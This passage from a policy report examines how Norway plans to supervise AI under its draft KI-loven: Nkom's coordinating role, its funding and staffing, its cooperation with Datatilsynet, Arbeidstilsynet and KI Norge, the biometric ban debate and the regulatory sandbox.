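The best way to divide supervision probably varies by area. For products, it makes sense to split the work among several authorities, because an inspector has to understand the lift or the medical device anyway. For education, central supervision loses less than it may seem to, since the authorities that supervise schools mostly check how municipalities run them and do not normally inspect software. The proposal is weakest on employment. Arbeidstilsynet, the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority, already inspects workplaces, but the draft would give it no supervisory responsibility for the AI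 that employers use to hire and manage people. Nkom could still lead, but it would need to involve Arbeidstilsynet from the start.

### Datatilsynet and remote biometric identification

Datatilsynet responded to the consultation on the proposed Act on 29 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Norwegian Data Protection Authority submitted consultation statement on proposed Act*. It sought a national ban on remote biometric identification, the identification of people without their participation, usually at a distance. Biometric Update's *Norway’s data privacy watchdog seeks ban on remote biometric identification* reported that it also wanted to be designated a market surveillance authority.

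The draft KI-loven would make Datatilsynet the market surveillance authority for police, border and justice systems, but only if the EEA Agreement covers those areas. If it does not, the proposed division would leave Datatilsynet with no market surveillance role under the law, and its influence would rest on the GDPR and Article 77 of the AI Act. Making it responsible for biometrics in shops and workplaces as well would avoid this and give those cases to an authority that already deals with biometric data.

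Like Datatilsynet, Forbrukerrådet wanted a ban, and it asked the ministry to use the national leeway in Article 5(5) of the Act to prohibit remote biometric identification generally, and commercial use in particular. The equality ombud also recommended a general ban. TEK Norge wanted Norwegian law to mirror the Act with no national additions, arguing that these raise costs for companies and may deter investment. That argument is reasonable in general but weaker here, because the Act expressly allows countries to have stricter laws on this technology. The government therefore has to decide whether any benefit of the technology justifies identifying people without their consent.

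### Approving the bodies that certify AI systems

Some biometric systems and many Annex I products need an outside body to certify them. The government has given Norsk akkreditering the job of assessing and monitoring these certifiers. It would check whether a company that wants to certify AI systems is competent to do so, but would not examine the systems itself.

An authority must then formally designate the certifier and notify the European Commission. The draft would leave designation to the authority in each sector, as Norway normally does under EU product law. Nkom supported Norsk akkreditering's role but wanted a single national authority to designate certifiers.

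Nkom's example was the EU directive on electromagnetic compatibility, which deals with electrical equipment that disturbs other equipment. The Directorate for Civil Protection and DFD share responsibility for it in Norway. A certifier that wants to work under the directive must send each of them an application and an annual report. Both authorities process the application, make a decision and register the certifier in the EU's database. The AI Act covers far more sectors, so the same arrangement could produce many more applications, and a certifier might not know which authorities to approach. Nkom argued that one authority could handle this work because Norsk akkreditering has already made the professional assessment and the remaining tasks are administrative.

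The argument is convincing for certifiers that work across sectors, but less so for a specialist in medical devices. Such a specialist already deals with a designating authority in the health field and would get a second one under Nkom's model. The choice therefore depends partly on what kinds of companies apply. Nkom did not say which authority should have the task.

Biometric systems for the police and immigration authorities are an exception. When such a system needs outside assessment, the AI Act requires the market surveillance authority to act as the certifier. If the EEA condition holds, Datatilsynet could therefore have to certify a police system before use and inspect it afterwards, although DFØ found in 2024 that Datatilsynet knew little about product safety and technical standards.

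## Who leads the AI work at Nkom, with what money, and what has been done

John-Eivind Velure is the director of Nkom. Espen Slette heads the Spectrum department, which is responsible for coordinating AI supervision nationally and for Nkom's own AI supervision, according to Nkom's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (March 2026).

### An AI task in a radio department

The Spectrum department mainly plans and assigns radio frequencies and represents Norway in the international bodies that agree on how countries use them. It also supervises radio equipment on the market, so the AI work has gone to the part of Nkom with the product experience that DFØ valued. Nkom runs about 65 measuring stations that monitor for radio interference, and it is adding machine learning so that the stations can analyse signals on the spot. This gives the agency some practical knowledge of the technology, although sorting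 radio signals is very different from judging whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly.

Nkom's organisation chart for 2025 has no AI unit. It shows three specialist departments, a department for administration and development, and two smaller units, one for communications and one for strategic analysis and sustainability. It is unclear whether Nkom has set up an AI unit since then. Such a unit would fit the strategy Nkom adopted in 2025, which has "Internet and artificial intelligence" as one of its four priority areas.

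### About four posts

Parliament first earmarked money for this work in June 2025, when it gave Nkom an extra NOK 2.6 million to cover both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, which Nkom will also coordinate in Norway. This was less than 1% of Nkom's operating funds.

DFD's *Tildelingsbrev 2026* (2026), the ministry's allocation letter of 16 February, gives Nkom NOK 7.8 million more for AI and NOK 7.5 million more for the DSA, within operating funds of NOK 297.7 million. Nkom must use part of the AI money to reserve one full-time post for the regulatory sandbox.

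The ministry did not say how many posts the AI money should pay for, but Nkom's accounts allow a rough estimate. A full-time post cost about NOK 1.16 million in wages in 2025, and wages made up 62% of operating costs. If a new post adds its usual share of rent, IT and travel, it costs almost NOK 1.9 million, so the NOK 7.8 million pays for about four posts. Spent entirely on wages, it would pay for between six and seven. The lower estimate is probably closer, though a few extra people would hardly need new offices. One post is for the sandbox, which leaves three or slightly more for all the other AI work. Nkom's staff worked 163 full-time equivalents in 2025.

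Nkom can add to this from its ordinary budget, and money may not be its main constraint. In 2025 it spent only 91% of its operating appropriation, down from 97% the year before. New funding that arrives mid-year is hard to spend before December, especially on specialists the agency first has to recruit. Nkom cannot easily use consultants instead, because the ministry has told it to use fewer of them where it can do the work itself.

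Parliament adjusted the budget again in the summer. DFD's *Supplerande tildelingsbrev nr. 2 for 2026* (2026), a ministry letter of 10 July, raised Nkom's operating funds to NOK 302.3 million. The increase was for a national security plan for digital infrastructure and for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, and it included no additional money for AI.

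The government's 2027 budget proposal includes a package of just over NOK 120 million for AI. In *Vil bruke 120 millioner kr på KI-tiltak og ny helsechat*, Rognsvåg (2026) listed what it would pay for, including a public health chatbot, shared infrastructure for generative AI in the public sector and faster processing of energy licences. The items add up to the whole package, and none is for Nkom. Jørgenrud (2026) reported in *Tek Norge om statsbudsjettet* that TEK Norge found the sum too small for the government's ambitions. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg had already rejected that criticism, arguing that the measures target areas where the money can have a large effect.

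Nkom could still get more money for AI in 2027, because the ministry put the 2026 increase in the agency's ordinary budget and could do so again. Otherwise, Nkom will have to prepare for the KI-loven with roughly its current staff. That may be enough for guidance and coordination, but it would not be enough to inspect AI in schools, workplaces and public services across the country, which the draft law would also require of Nkom.

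### The supervisory network

In June 2025, DFD asked Nkom to propose how the authorities that will supervise AI should work together, and to consider whether they needed their own network. The ministry also asked Nkom to look for lessons in existing arrangements, such as the Directorate for Civil Protection's coordination of product supervision. It wanted a draft by 15 October and a final version by 14 November.

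Nkom proposed a network of the authorities that the government eventually designates, which it considered essential for consistent supervision and for building skills. The ministry agreed and in February 2026 instructed Nkom to establish and lead the network. Nkom must also be ready to give guidance, handle enquiries and carry out supervision when the Act takes effect in Norway.

A network suits a coordinator that cannot overrule the other authorities. If its members agree early on how to interpret a requirement, fewer disputes will arise later. They can also share the few specialists they have. But a network only works if the other authorities have staff to send, and the extra money for Nkom does not help them with that. The government has also not formally designated the members yet, so for now Nkom can only bring together the likely members.

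Nkom is building a similar network for the DSA with the media, consumer and data protection authorities. It delivered its final proposal in January 2026, after the ministry agreed to a later deadline. The experience should be useful, but three partners are much easier to coordinate than the dozen or so authorities that will supervise AI.

The ministry has not set up a good way to measure the result. Its 2026 letter placed the AI assignments under the goal of modern networks and services at reasonable prices. The indicators Nkom must report on under this goal cover broadband and mobile coverage, competition, and measures to make telecoms services inclusive, but not AI. Nkom can therefore report that the network exists, but nobody has asked it to show that the authorities apply the Act more consistently as a result. The ministry and Nkom are due to review the goals for the 2027 letter, which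 would be a good time to add an indicator for this.

### Who guides on what

Guidance is the part of the job that Nkom can already do. The ministry has divided it among three agencies:

- Nkom guides on the AI Act.
- Datatilsynet guides on data protection.
- KI Norge, the national AI unit in Digdir, guides on responsible innovation, development and use of AI, and promotes it.

Many users will have questions for all three bodies, even though the division between them is formally clear. For example, a municipality that wants a chatbot to answer parents' questions about kindergarten places could get help from KI Norge to plan the project and learn from others. Nkom could explain what the municipality has to tell parents about the chatbot and whether the system might be high-risk. Datatilsynet could explain what the municipality may do with the personal details parents type in.

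DFD recognised the problem and gave the agencies identical assignments to work out the boundaries, with Nkom in charge. Digdir received its assignment in a supplementary letter, DFD's *Tildelingsbrev 2025*. In 2025 the three agencies signed an agreement that sets out how they will govern their cooperation, and they formed a working group on guidance. They are developing a shared web portal that will direct people to the public sector's help with AI. Digdir leads that work and will run the portal, and Nkom contributes. In its 2026 letter, the ministry left the portal's deadline to later talks.

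A portal shows people where to ask, but the agencies may still give different answers, most likely KI Norge and Nkom. KI Norge is supposed to speed up the adoption of AI (Kragh, 2026, *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*), while Nkom has to explain the legal limits. A company that starts a project with encouragement from KI Norge could later learn from Nkom that its system is high-risk. Since the ministry made Nkom the guidance authority for the Act, KI Norge should leave questions about risk classes to Nkom, even if that slows down KI Norge's advice.

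### The sandbox and KI Norge

In the regulatory sandbox, the authorities will help companies find and handle risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and comply with the AI Act and other laws. The ministry particularly wants start-ups and small and medium-sized companies to benefit. It also expects the authorities to learn from the projects how the rules work in practice. The sandbox may therefore be as useful to Nkom as to the companies, because Nkom has never supervised most of the areas it would be given.

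The three agencies share the work on the sandbox, which is part of KI Norge. Datatilsynet will take part in projects that use personal data and oversee how they use it. It also has its own, older sandbox for privacy-friendly innovation, so the agencies will have to explain to applicants which one to choose. Nkom needs to be involved because it may later supervise the same systems, and the sandbox's advice would be of little use to a company if the supervisor then interpreted the Act differently.

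Digdir led the planning of the sandbox in 2025. The ministry asked for a final plan by 10 September and a proposal on organisation and decision-making by 14 November. In February 2026 the ministry told Nkom to prioritise establishing the sandbox, so the agencies had not completed it by then. EU members have until August 2027 to establish theirs, which leaves Norway some time.

In June 2026, Kragh presented Hans Christian Holte as the incoming director of KI Norge. Holte had a team in place by late September. In *KI i offentlig sektor 2026*, Sommerfeldt (2026) describes presenting the lessons from a conference on AI in the public sector to that team.

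The government wants to give KI Norge NOK 30 million in 2027 for safety and the evaluation of AI models, and to have it cooperate more closely with other countries. The sum is almost four times what Nkom got for all its AI work in 2026. If parliament approves the money, much of the state's ability to test AI models may end up in the agency that promotes AI, while Nkom, which coordinates supervision, has only a few specialists.

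This arrangement makes some sense because a small country can hardly afford two teams of model evaluators, and Nkom could draw on KI Norge's results. But Digdir may become a provider of AI systems, which was one of DFØ's main reasons for not making Digdir the coordinator. If Nkom had to investigate a Digdir service, it could not credibly ask Digdir's own evaluators to test it. Nkom would need either some testing capacity of its own or an agreement with somebody outside Digdir.

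### Contact with EU bodies

In *Norges KI-tilsyn*, Eckhoff named the Commission's AI Office and the AI Board as Nkom's main contacts in its role as single point of contact. On the AI Board, representatives of the member states coordinate how they apply the Act.

Nkom does not mention attending the AI Board in its account of its 2025 AI work. Norway's access to such EU bodies can be uncertain before a law is part of the EEA Agreement. In June 2025, the ministry asked Nkom to take part in the corresponding board for the DSA, provided the EU first opened it to Norway. The ministry set no such condition for AI when it told Nkom to represent Norway in the relevant forums.

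Attending AI meetings matters even while Nkom has no powers, because the member states are now settling how to interpret the rules that Norway will later adopt, and Nkom will have to explain those interpretations to Norwegian companies. In February 2026 the ministry asked Nkom to submit an overview of all its international cooperation by 31 March and said that future annual reports must include one. The report for 2026 should therefore show which AI meetings Nkom has attended.

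### AI among Nkom's other new duties

AI is one of several large tasks Nkom has received since the start of 2025. Velure described strong growth within the agency. The table shows the increases in Nkom's 2026 budget after the July changes, based on DFD's letters.

| Purpose | Increase in 2026 (NOK million) |
|---|---|
| Telecoms security and preparedness measures | About 220 |
| New emergency network | 200 |
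| AI | 7.8 |
| Digital Services Act | 7.5 |
| Capacity at Nkom to carry out the security plan | 2.6 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 1.95 |

The two largest sums pay for much more than staff, so they are not directly comparable with the AI money, but they still reflect the ministry's priorities. The ministry gave security and preparedness the highest priority at Nkom in 2026, with the emergency network and the security plan first within that field. For AI, it used the word "prioritise" only about the sandbox, which another agency hosts.

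The emergency network is the communication system for the police, fire and health services. The government moved responsibility for the new version to DFD in August 2025, and Nkom took over its planning, construction and future operation. The network will have about 150,000 users, according to *200 millioner mer til nytt nødnett* (Fossen, 2026), and the government has proposed NOK 324.5 million for it in 2027. Users must be able to start moving to the new network by the end of 2029, and all must have moved by the end of 2031. The ministry called the timetable very tight and warned that delays would be very expensive.

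The emergency network has its own budget line, so it does not take money directly from AI work, and it belongs to the Security department, not Slette's department. But the two tasks share a director and an administration. If the KI-loven takes effect in 2027, Nkom will have to build up AI supervision during some of the most demanding years of the network project.

Nkom is also spending more time on data centres, which it began supervising in 2025. It had registered 84 by the end of that year. In the July letter, the ministry asked Nkom to go beyond supervision, help develop the conditions for the industry and become a leading source of knowledge about it. The letter covered six matters, from local radio to the electricity used for cryptocurrency, but AI was not one of them.

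The Spectrum department's other work may compete most with AI for Slette's attention. In 2026 Nkom had to assign a new frequency band, set up a scheme for another and deal with licences for local FM radio. It was also preparing for the world radio conference in 2027, where countries negotiate international rules for radio frequencies. The government hopes to present the bill for the KI-loven in the same year.
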